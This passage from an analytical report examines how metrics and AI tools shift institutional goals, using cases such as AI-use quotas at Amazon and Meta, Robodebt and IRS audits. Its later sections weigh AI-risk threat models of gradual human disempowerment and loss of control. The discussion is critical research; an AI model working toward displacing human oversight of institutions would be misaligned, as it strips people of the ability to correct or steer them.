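| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (salespeople only) | +7% | +1% to +15% |

Total use fell by 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the fall, which suggests that the higher quota had mainly led people to submit filler. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month.

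The estimated change in work-related queries is small but uncertain. The confidence interval includes a loss of 14 a month, and the estimated loss grows to 8.7 if each branch has its own trend in the model. Employees who had stayed close to the old quota cut about 20 work-related queries a month, along with about 39 repeated or off-task ones. Some of those 20 may have been filler on work topics, but others may have been useful.

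The time people saved can't easily explain the 7 percent rise in sales. If a query takes two minutes, asking 30 fewer saves only an hour a month. Gong and colleagues also found that salespeople sold slightly less in months when they submitted more repeated or off-task queries, and slightly more when they submitted more work-related ones. But going by those correlations, the change in queries would account for a rise of only about 0.7 percent. The rush to meet the quota may have taken salespeople away from customers at a busy time of the month, or the lower pressure may have helped in some other way. Leaving out any one branch made little difference to the estimate, but the sales figures come from only eight branches.

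The study measures the effect of lowering a quota, not of introducing one. No branch abolished its quota, so it is unknown whether the company would have done better or worse without quotas. The study also has no data on whether employees used the answers they got, or on the performance of anyone outside sales.

### Amazon's ranking and its new guidelines

By May 2026 Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). An internal ranking, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, using computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. This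 practice became known as *tokenmaxxing*. Employees were told that their token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon closed the ranking in late spring and said it had been a test version, not a formal or approved tool. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell asked employees not to treat using AI as an end in itself. The company adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as counting AI-assisted code that ships. This is closer to measuring useful work than a token count is, but if that description is right, an engineer who ships good code without AI would get no credit.

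In October Amazon revised its guidelines for what it expects of software engineers. Earlier versions had avoided naming particular technologies, and after some debate the company's senior engineers again defined the job by its effect on customers, the business and teams. The accompanying memo calls counts of AI use "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could increase costs and make software more complex. It also tells engineers that if AI does not help with their work, they have learned something useful rather than failed, and should explain why to their manager.

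But Amazon kept the counts, arguing in the memo that they correlate well with the results that matter. The memo advises managers to look at teams near the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams near the 90th to check that heavy use brings matching gains. It leaves open whether the counts affect performance reviews or promotions. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) observes that the company welcomes reports that AI did not help but also counts who does not use it. Engineers may therefore hesitate to report that AI did not help.

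A correlation is also weak support for the counts. Teams that already work well may be quicker to adopt AI, and to identify teams that are falling behind, the memo relies partly on output metrics that it also describes as flawed, such as the number of code changes. At the medical-device company, the total number of queries a salesperson submitted had no clear relationship with sales.

### Meta's ranking and the layoffs lawsuit

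An employee at Meta built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which ordered roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Nobody could read that much text in a month, so automated agents must have processed most of it. The ranking disappeared after the news site The Information reported on it.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has praised heavy use of AI. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was five to ten times as productive. Bosworth justified the cost by the engineer's output, but employees could easily conclude that a high token count alone would impress him.

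In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of the affected employees sued, alleging that the company had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports their claim that these systems drew on data such as keystrokes and token use. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as for illness or a new child. They argue that people on leave could not build up many of the scores and that Meta made no allowance for this.

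Meta denies the claims and says the decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a human resources director at the company said in a declaration that business leaders had used neutral criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure and skills. The director also said that AI made none of the choices and that nobody lost a job because of leave or disability. Even if people made every choice, they could have relied on ratings that rewarded AI use, but nobody has established that this happened.

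On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs, because arbitration could later compensate the workers for lost jobs and pay. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits" but did not find that the workers were likely to win. Private arbitrators will decide the claims, according to Wiessner, and the judge said he might reconsider his ruling if he received evidence about whether and how Meta used AI. A request for a longer-lasting injunction was still pending in July.

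### Gaming or a new goal

Employees who repeated queries or gave agents pointless tasks were gaming a measure. This would be goal drift only if management also came to value AI use even when it didn't help the work. The evidence so far shows gaming at the medical-device company and at Amazon, but not goal drift.

The medical-device company lowered its quota because employees complained about the burden. It had not discovered the filler, although it held the text of every query. The researchers classified what must have been about four million queries in only five days, so the company could at least have checked a sample. It was careless not to, but managers who do not know they are rewarding filler may still want better work.

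Amazon's managers did find out, and they closed the ranking, as one would expect if they wanted useful software. But they kept other counts that they knew were flawed. If those counts bring rewards, keeping them could be an early sign of drift. Amazon may also see wide use of AI as a way for its engineers to learn, however, in which case using AI is still a means to an end.

To tell the difference, an outsider would need cases in which AI use and good work diverge. If two engineers delivered equally good results and the one who used less AI got a lower rating, management would seem to value the use itself. Amazon could check what later happened to engineers who reported that AI did not help them. At Meta, proof that people on leave lost their jobs over low token counts would be strong evidence, because those counts did not measure how well they worked. But if Meta's leaders had openly decided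 to keep the heaviest users, this would be an authorised change rather than drift, whether or not it was lawful.

The earlier goals are fairly clear. The medical-device company wanted employees to find information faster, and Amazon's guidelines were to judge engineers by results. The AI tools are learned models, but the companies measured their use with simple counts, which made the quality of the work no easier to judge. The documented changes are in how employees used their time and computing power. The public evidence does not show that either company changed whom it promotes.

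Without AI, companies might have chosen another poor measure. Software companies were counting lines of code long before they had language models. Automatic logs made AI use so easy to count that one Meta employee could rank the whole workforce by it, and Amazon says it never formally approved its own ranking. But the pressure to use AI came from management. The medical-device company imposed its quota because employees were ignoring an assistant it had already built, and Amazon told engineers in its memo that they risk being left behind if they do not learn to use AI.

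## What the cases share, and whether the tools caused the change

At Amazon and the medical-device company, people changed how they worked, but there is little sign that managers changed what they wanted. Some other institutions did change their goals. In the comparison below, evidence of drift is strong if records establish what the earlier goal was, that it changed, and that nobody with the authority to change it chose to do so. It is moderate if the goal clearly changed but it is unclear whether anyone authorised the change. It is weak if the goal may not have changed, or if managers chose the change themselves.

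| Case | Goal before | What the tool could do | What changed | Would it have changed without the tool? | Evidence of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-loan leads (CarCorp) | People whom dealers would finance | Learned model: sort credit scores above and below 500 | The definition of a good lead | Unlikely: the model needed a target with data | None: the model never ran |
| Telecoms sales | Revenue, through close contact with customers | Learned models: predict sales opportunities | Account managers lost their jobs | Possibly, to cut staff | Weak |
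| Dutch police station | Patrols where they do most good | Learned model: predict crime by area | Intelligence officers gained influence over patrols | Unlikely | Weak |
| Trainee hiring (MultiCo) | A diverse intake chosen without bias | Learned model: compare applicants with 40 top performers | Uniform treatment outweighed evidence of good work | Possibly: older tests also screened people out | Moderate |
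| Robodebt | Correct payment for each fortnight | Fixed rule: average a year's earnings | Debts without proof | The search for savings, yes; these debts, probably not | Strong |
| Michigan unemployment fraud | Correct payments and proven fraud | Automated decisions, often from averaged wages | Fraud findings without staff | Unclear | Moderate |
| Amsterdam welfare | Fair treatment of applicants | Learned model: flag applications | Nothing: the city stopped | Not applicable | None |
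| US tax audits | All unpaid tax | Rules and risk scores: check credit claims | Audits concentrated on low earners' credits | Largely | Moderate |
| Facebook moderation, 2019 | Less harm, mostly by answering complaints | Learned models: find posts before users report them | Less time for complaints | Partly: cost cuts were likely anyway | Moderate |
| Texas essays | Measuring reading and writing, and ranking schools | Learned model: reproduce graders' scores | Fewer graders, more contested scores | Possibly, to save money | Weak |
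| Wisconsin dropouts | More graduates and smaller gaps | Learned model: rank students by risk | No recorded change in help | Not applicable | None |
| Targets for AI use | Better or faster work | Simple counts of queries or tokens | Filler queries and pointless tasks | Possibly, with another poor measure | None: staff gamed the counts |

The employers that used pymetrics or PSG are missing because nobody recorded what they looked for in applicants beforehand.

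These ratings partly reflect how thoroughly each case was investigated. A Royal Commission could compel evidence about Robodebt, but nobody had that power over the police station or MultiCo. Researchers and journalists also tend to pick cases in which something went wrong, so five moderate or strong ratings out of twelve don't indicate how common drift is. Drift doesn't require sophisticated AI, though, since Robodebt, the clearest case, used no learned model.

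### How the goals moved

Sometimes the available data determined what a model would predict. CarCorp wanted data on dealers' decisions but had credit ranges instead, MultiCo used the appraisal scores it already kept, and Pymetrics trained its models on data about the people its clients employed at the time. This can narrow a tool's goal while people are building it. It doesn't prove that the institution later followed the narrower goal, and of these three, only MultiCo also has a documented change in its decisions. Missing data does little to explain the target at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because the agency already had random audits that recorded errors of every kind.

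Elsewhere, staff time and money shifted toward the task that the tool had made cheap, as in Robodebt, Michigan, the IRS, Facebook and Texas's spending on graders. This can happen even if nobody transfers any employees. If the IRS had started with equal numbers of examiners working by mail and in person, its staff losses in the 2010s would have raised the share working by mail from 50 percent to between 53 and 59 percent, even though both groups shrank. The shift can also reverse, as it did at Facebook when the reviewers returned in 2020.

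At MultiCo, the human resources (HR) department's responsibility for fairness and its software strengthened each other. The Dutch intelligence officers also gained standing from a model, but they did so by correcting it. The Australian compliance branch may be another example, because its job was to find overpayments and data-matching gave it a long list of discrepancies to pursue.

Finally, people who could have objected lost their influence or their jobs. The telecoms company dismissed its account managers, MultiCo's managers could no longer overrule a low score, and Robodebt's compliance officers warned their superiors without effect. This makes drift hard to undo, because the same people often know how to do the work the old way.

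Amsterdam, Wisconsin and PSG show none of these changes, and neither do the companies with AI-use targets. One difference is that in all five cases with moderate or strong evidence, the people affected by mistakes had little power to correct them. A welfare recipient had to find payslips from years before, and a rejected applicant never met a manager. By contrast, when the medical-device company's employees complained about their quota, headquarters halved it, and Texas districts can pay for a second reading. Twelve cases are too few to establish a rule, but this difference seems to matter at least as much as how advanced the software was.

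### What the experiments on surrogation found

People may also start to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for, which is called surrogation. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) tested this in two experiments that varied how managers earned their pay. Participants were most likely to confuse a measure with the strategy when their pay depended on that measure alone, and less likely when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. The tendency persisted after the incentive ended, so it was not just a way to earn more.

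Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers who chose the strategy themselves were less prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. Paul Black and colleagues later found that people can surrogate on a measure just because someone gives it to them, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. An experiment described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* suggests that freedom to adapt the measures helps, particularly when business conditions change quickly.

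Jeremiah Bentley used chess to separate surrogation from gaming, as Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes. Experienced players bet on who would win from a series of positions. They could see a simple count of the pieces, which ignores where the pieces stand. Bentley also had a chess program's score for each position, which takes both into account. In one pair of positions, the program scored the leading side's advantage at 4.34 and 4.36, but the piece counts were 4 and 0. A good player should bet about the same on both, so Bentley measured bias as

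bias = average bet when the advantage is in pieces − average bet when it is in position

The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss who divided a bonus among four of them, then for themselves again. The boss saw the piece counts and the bets but not the boards. All the players wrote explanations, but only half had a boss who could read them. Among players whose boss could not, bias rose while they worked for the boss, which is gaming. It stayed high when they returned to betting for themselves, although it could now only cost them money. This suggests they had come to believe in the count, though habit may explain some of it. Players whose boss read their explanations showed no such change.

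*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) is less convincing. Eighty online participants played the manager of a water plant and chose among nine treatments, with higher-numbered treatments saving more money but making the water worse. The average choice was 4.56 among those on fixed pay and 6.98 among those who received a fifth of the savings. But participants who shared in the savings also earned more by choosing higher-numbered treatments, so they may have understood the harm and wanted the bonus. Whether the organisational culture was rigid or flexible made no significant difference, though with 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

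None of these experiments used a learned model's score as the misleading measure. In Bentley's experiment, the software supplied the better measure and the simple count misled people. There is more relevant evidence on how people respond to numbers in general and to AI judges.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of symbols, 51.6 percent chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33 percent when the formats were reversed. In a similar choice between restaurants, the format did not significantly change which attribute people called more important. An institution's operative goal can likewise change while its mission statement stays the same. The format's effect on choices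 was weaker when the numbers were harder to process.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images each, and told some that ChatGPT would judge the results and others that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and pasted in text about twice as often. Overall, ChatGPT graded their captions lower than the other group's, while human graders graded them slightly higher. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher grades to those written for a person. But the choice of judge had affected length, so this comparison may be between different kinds of writers.

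Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while hiring three graduate students to do it cost $6,480. That difference gives employers a strong reason to use AI judges, regardless of how the judges affect the work. Two experiments described in American Accounting Association conference abstracts (2026) had conflicting results on that effect. Michele Fumagalli found that AI judges reduced creativity, but only when they gave numerical scores that affected rewards. Kyle Mao and colleagues found that people shared more and better ideas when the evaluator was an AI.

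Surrogation plausibly played a part in some cases, but few of the accounts record what people believed. Several Robodebt officials knew that averaging was unreliable, and Amazon's engineering leaders called their own counts deeply flawed. MultiCo's HR team is a better candidate, but it doesn't fit the experiments well. HR had chosen both the aim and the tool, yet it trusted the score more than the managers did, and they had chosen neither. Choosing a strategy may help people remember what a measure is for, but choosing the measure also gives them a reason to defend it.

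### Politics and budgets

Pressure for savings or stricter enforcement came before the software in Australia, in Michigan and at the IRS, so the institutions may have already changed their goals and used the tools only to carry them out.

Australia and Michigan give some evidence against this. The Australian department rarely averaged earnings until it needed large savings, so the method alone had not changed its goal. Michigan's agency was under pressure to find fraud well before it stopped using staff to check accusations, so pressure alone apparently had not been enough to change its goal either. The simplest reading is that pressure gave each agency a reason to change and the tool made one change easy. This conclusion rests on only two agencies, which operate under different laws.

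Politics explains more of what happened at the IRS, whose focus on credits dates back to the 1997 political deal. Meta's 2025 decision to cut back automated detection suggests that a firm decision by leaders can also outweigh what a tool makes easy.

### Priorities that were there all along

A related objection is that the tools revealed what institutions had always pursued. In practice, the telecoms company's goal was revenue before anyone built a model, and Texas already used its tests to rank schools. MultiCo's managers had their own preferences long before software was trained on their appraisal scores to find people like those they rated highly.

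Before Robodebt, the agency paid officers to review about 20,000 selected files a year and to seek evidence before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, a person's failure to reply was enough for it to raise one. The earlier checks suggest that the agency once cared whether debts were real, so the change is hard to explain as long-standing indifference.

A tool can also change an institution by copying it faithfully. Suppose caseworkers choose a quick case over a difficult one seven times in ten. A model that learns to predict their choice, and always selects the more likely option, will choose the quick case every time. The caseworkers already preferred quick cases, but they still chose the difficult one three times in ten, and the model never does. Their inconsistency left room for other purposes. Cowgill expected algorithms to learn something from this kind of inconsistency too, because erratic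 screeners let through some people they would usually reject.

It can be useful for a tool to reveal an old priority. Researchers' estimates of how IRS audits fell on Black taxpayers made an old choice visible enough for a senator to ask about it, and the IRS promised to change its audits.

### Law schools changed without AI

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on law schools is the best evidence that measurement can change an institution's goals without AI. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes schools that redirected money, redefined jobs and gamed the ranking formula. Some moved applicants with lower test scores into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking did not count. Administrators did this even when they thought the ranking was a poor measure of a school.

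The same researchers argued in *Strength in Numbers?* (2006) that law schools would benefit from having several rankings, as business schools did, because no single formula would then have so much power. Choi and colleagues' finding about pay based on several measures also suggests that using more than one measure helps, although it concerns how individuals think rather than the pressure on whole schools.

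The older explanation accounts well for the AI-use targets and for much of Facebook's proactive rate, where a number made doubtful work look successful. It accounts less well for CarCorp, whose model could not run without a target variable, and for Robodebt, where cheap processing made it seem possible to pursue every discrepancy. AI can also create new things to count. Reworked, a trade publication, suggests, without giving measurements, that employees learn to make quotable remarks in meetings once AI summaries become the record of who contributed. Nobody could have set a target for remarks quoted in summaries when the only record was a colleague's memory.

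Law schools also had less choice, because they could not stop a magazine from ranking them. Amsterdam, by contrast, ended its own pilot, and the Dutch officers built a spreadsheet. An institution that owns its tool can change the target or switch the tool off, so it has less excuse for blaming the tool than a dean had for blaming the ranking.

In the cases with moderate or strong evidence, the tools usually contributed to the change but did not start it. They had the most influence over which parts of the work survived when money was short. Student essays may be an exception, but there is not yet a documented case of a school changing its goals because of generative AI.

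### Whether redefining a goal is bad

When an institution shifts its goal towards what a tool can measure, it may neglect something important, or it may replace a vague aim with a better one. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, takes the pessimistic view. It examines systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then base decisions on the predictions. Developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper argues that the systems tend to fail by those standards. The outcome a model can predict often differs from the one that matters, and even with an accurate prediction, people may not know how to help. The paper concludes that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it.

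Wisconsin's dropout scores fit this criticism closely, since schools learned which students were at risk but not what to do about it. The criticism doesn't apply to Robodebt, because it averaged people's past earnings and made no predictions.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more hopeful in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People who make decisions can hide their reasons, even from themselves. To build an algorithm, someone has to specify the outcome it should predict and the data it may use. Others can later inspect those choices and test alternatives. Kleinberg and his co-authors think this could make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires organisations to keep records and open them to scrutiny.

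Both papers treat the choice of target as a decision about values. They differ mainly over whether people will question the target once it is explicit, and the cases support each side. Researchers could calculate what the IRS lost by using a narrower target, and pymetrics' records showed differences between jobs that were not visible in the pooled figures. But CarCorp's threshold was explicit to the people who built the model, and none of them debated what it would mean for borrowers. Robodebt's officials also knew what they were calculating, but the proposal that reached Cabinet left it out. Making a target explicit helps only if people with the power and a reason to object see it.

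Business writers often recommend letting AI change an organisation's measures. *The Future of Strategic Measurement* (Schrage, Kiron and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 3,043 managers for MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. About a third said their organisations used AI to create new performance measures. Of that group, 34 percent reported greater financial benefit, compared with 11 percent of the others.

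This is a correlation between two things the same managers reported. Profitable companies can better afford the analysts and software, and a manager who is enthusiastic about AI may credit it with both better measures and better results. BCG also sponsored the research and has an AI business. Even if the figures are accurate, two-thirds of the organisations using AI in this way did not report the benefit.

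The survey report's examples are more persuasive. The furniture retailer Wayfair used to count a lost sale whenever a customer did not buy a particular product. It found that in 50 to 60 percent of these cases the customer had bought a similar product instead, so it began to measure sales across the category. The shipping company Maersk used models to compare loading ships as fast as possible with making sure they left on time. It chose punctuality, although managers had tended to favour speed. AI helped both companies correct a poor proxy without changing the purpose behind it.

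These companies could also check a new measure against sales or deliveries. A welfare agency has no such figure for whether it treated people correctly. This may be why the encouraging examples come mostly from business and the worst failures from government.

Companies can lose that check too. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review praises a coaching app from the HR services company ADP, whose users became 10 percent more productive on average. It suggests that if using the app came to predict good performance, companies might judge managers partly on whether they followed machine-generated recommendations for supporting their staff. A manager who had good reason to ignore a recommendation would then score worse than one who followed it, even if their team did better work.

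## Whether changes in single institutions add up across society

A welfare agency and a social media company can each shift towards what their software does easily without changing the direction of society. Suppose each of 100 institutions moves 10 percent of its budget either towards easily measured work or away from it, with equal chances. Most of the moves will cancel out, and the average shift will typically be about 1 percent in one direction or the other. If something pushes all 100 the same way, the average shift will be the full 10 percent. Changes in single institutions add up only if something pushes many of them the same way and the courts, voters and competitors that normally correct them fail to do so.

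Several writers on AI risk argue that both could happen. Put together, their argument has five steps.

1. AI makes people better at pursuing easily measured goals faster than it makes them better at pursuing other goals.
2. Institutions shift towards the easily measured goals.
3. AI replaces the people whose work and consent used to keep institutions tied to human interests.
4. Institutions that have drifted push others to drift too, instead of being corrected by them.
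5. People lose the ability to steer society, although nobody decided that they should.

### Why easy goals might pull ahead

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for the first two steps in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because trial and error can't show whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap between what we can achieve on measurable goals and on hard-to-measure ones, because it can search a huge number of strategies for those that improve a measurement.

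Goals that are easy to measure have always been easier to pursue. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that Christiano's argument therefore requires the gap between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine-learning models than for people and the institutions they have built. Christiano offers a scenario but no measurements. The cases give little evidence of a larger gap, since Robodebt, the clearest example of drift, used only arithmetic, not machine learning.

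One of Christiano's predictions was that law enforcement would one day drive down complaints partly by suppressing them. Facebook did something similar in 2019 when it made posts harder to report, though it was also trying to save money.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and cooperation. For example, a government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

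If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes on AI companies and police its citizens with machines. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to care about voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison supports the idea that governments are more accountable when they depend on their citizens, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions may survive without that dependence.

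The cases give mixed evidence on whether relying on human labour protects people. In Michigan, reviewers rejected a much larger share of the automated fraud findings than of those in which staff had played some part. But Australian staff applied Robodebt's averaging by hand for a year, which shows that an institution can get workers to do harm even when it needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might fail to correct another. Companies can lobby the state that is supposed to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies, governments and individuals also face the same incentives to adopt AI, which would push them all in the same direction.

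### Goals that nobody sets

The definition of goal drift works for a welfare agency because a minister or board can authorise changes to its goals. Humanity has no such authority, so every change in its direction would count as drift.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) more aptly define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity's goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another, and humanity loses control when it can no longer set new goals or act on them. This could happen through many local decisions to delegate work to AI, even if each decision is reasonable.

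Their example of humanity in control is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed it thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it began to recover. Their examples of losing control are less convincing. They warn that organisations may let AI set their strategy, and that such systems favour revenue, cost and market share because these are easy to count. Their evidence is that companies sell AI consulting, which shows that a market exists but not that any client's goals changed.

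Chin and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that small losses must add up. An institution can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Amsterdam's model behaved in ways its developers had not intended, but the city could still end the pilot.

### What 41 million scientific papers show

The only large measurement of a collective effect comes from science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and experts who labelled a sample of 1,320 papers mostly agreed with it. The model classified 310,957 papers, 0.75 percent of the total, as using AI.

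Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered less ground. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew 1,000 papers at random from a field and calculated

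knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

where **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i* and **c** is the average position of all 1,000. The extent is therefore the distance from the centre of the sample to its most remote paper. They repeated this 1,000 times in each field for AI papers and 1,000 times for the rest. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers, and AI papers covered less ground in more than 70 percent of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

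Data seems to be part of the reason. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and that this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onward. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's funding or earlier citations. Scientists apparently applied AI to questions it could handle, much as CarCorp chose a target its records could supply.

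This could happen without any university changing its goals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the indicators that rise when researchers adopt AI are the ones academic evaluation counts most easily. If papers and citations already decide careers, researchers have a reason to move towards data-rich topics even when nobody thinks those topics matter more.

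### How much the study proves

The threefold difference in output mostly reflects who uses AI. In its analysis of careers, the study classed anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. This rule selects for prolific scientists even if AI doesn't increase their output. If a random 0.75 percent of papers used AI, someone with 10 papers would have a 7 percent chance of being classed as an AI scientist, and someone with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance.

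Hao and colleagues also compared people who began using AI in their third year with others who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published about 10 percent more papers a year and received 24 percent more citations. But the people who chose AI may have differed in ways their early records did not show, and the researchers say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the difference.

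According to the study's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but this figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the range of topics covered overall. That range would shrink only if the AI papers replaced broader work that people would otherwise have done, which the study doesn't measure.

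Knowledge extent is also a proxy. It depends on the most remote paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, showed the same trend. AI papers share a vocabulary of neural networks and training data, which could make them look closer together than their subjects are. A narrower field is also not necessarily worse. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a sub-field's extent and either its citations or a standard measure of how much its papers break with earlier work.

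Another study, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, broadened research. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar rise. AlphaFold2 supplied data that had been missing, whereas most of the AI in the larger study analysed existing data.

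The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which limited AI draws scientists towards familiar topics and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel ones. Most of the period Hao and colleagues studied came before generative AI. Their results for papers since 2023, which they call preliminary, look similar.

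### Whether institutions correct one another

In the earlier cases, legal advice ended Robodebt's averaging, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, and Amsterdam's politicians ended the city's pilot. These cases suggest that when one institution's goals drift, others don't simply follow.

But correction was often slow, and it worked best for people with a legal entitlement. Michigan paid a settlement only years after its software had stopped making fraud findings. No court ordered MultiCo to interview the applicants it had rejected. Elections could also contribute to these problems as well as correct them. Elected politicians demanded the savings behind Robodebt and made the 1997 deal that directed US tax audits towards low earners.

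These corrections are consistent with the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns a future in which AI has replaced the people who make them. Lawyers, tribunal members and whistleblowers all challenged Robodebt. None of the twelve cases shows what would happen if software did their jobs too, so the cases cannot refute the prediction, but they also give it little support.

Competition can correct a company when its customers notice the damage. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it cut back on hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got worse, particularly in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted the cuts had gone too far and began hiring again. A welfare agency doesn't face this pressure, because claimants cannot switch to another agency. Competition can also spread drift, as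 it did among the law schools that chased the same ranking.

The fullest published criticism is *Why do we need social singularity?* by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), which objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers. History suggests they would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently, making a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

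The point about countries is stronger, because the same pressure would have to work through very different laws. The point about resistance is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and protests, and argue that these lose their force when employers and governments no longer need the people involved. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Among the cases, the medical-device company halved its quota after employees complained, but it still needed those employees. The telecoms account managers only pretended to cooperate, and lost their jobs. Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the transition safe, either, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

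### Whether better AI will measure what matters

More capable AI might remove the problem by measuring things that used to be too vague or expensive to measure. AlphaFold2 did something similar for proteins, and Wayfair used AI to replace a misleading count of lost sales. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. He thinks the systems will later become too complicated for people to fix by reasoning. People will then have to improve the proxies by trial and error, which also requires an easily measured target.

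*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. As AI turns more of the world into data, it also expands the range of work it can take over. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows. Using AI to check the results may not help if both systems have the same blind spots.

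This is a theoretical result, and random checks weaken it. Reviewers who examine 400 randomly chosen cases can estimate an error rate to within about 5 percentage points, whether there are 10,000 cases or 10 million. They will miss most individual mistakes but can still learn whether the system as a whole is failing. This works only if a person can recognise a mistake on seeing it, which nobody can do for a decision whose effects will take 20 years to appear.

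In the cases, however, institutions often had a better measure and did not act on it. The IRS had its random audits, and the agency running Robodebt had tribunal decisions against the scheme. More measurement would probably not have changed what either agency did. This counts against the expectation that better AI will solve the problem, but also against Christiano's argument, because it suggests that the choice of goal mattered more than how easy it was to measure.

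### The least supported step

The claim that one institution's drift causes others to drift has the least evidence. Several institutions did shift towards cheap, countable work, and some removed people who might have objected. But none of the twelve cases clearly shows one institution's drift causing another's. Texas comes closest, because the state's school grades led districts to pay for rescoring where a few points would matter, but that pressure came from the grades rather than from AI. Even the tobacco industry, which influenced governments for decades, eventually faced much stricter laws.

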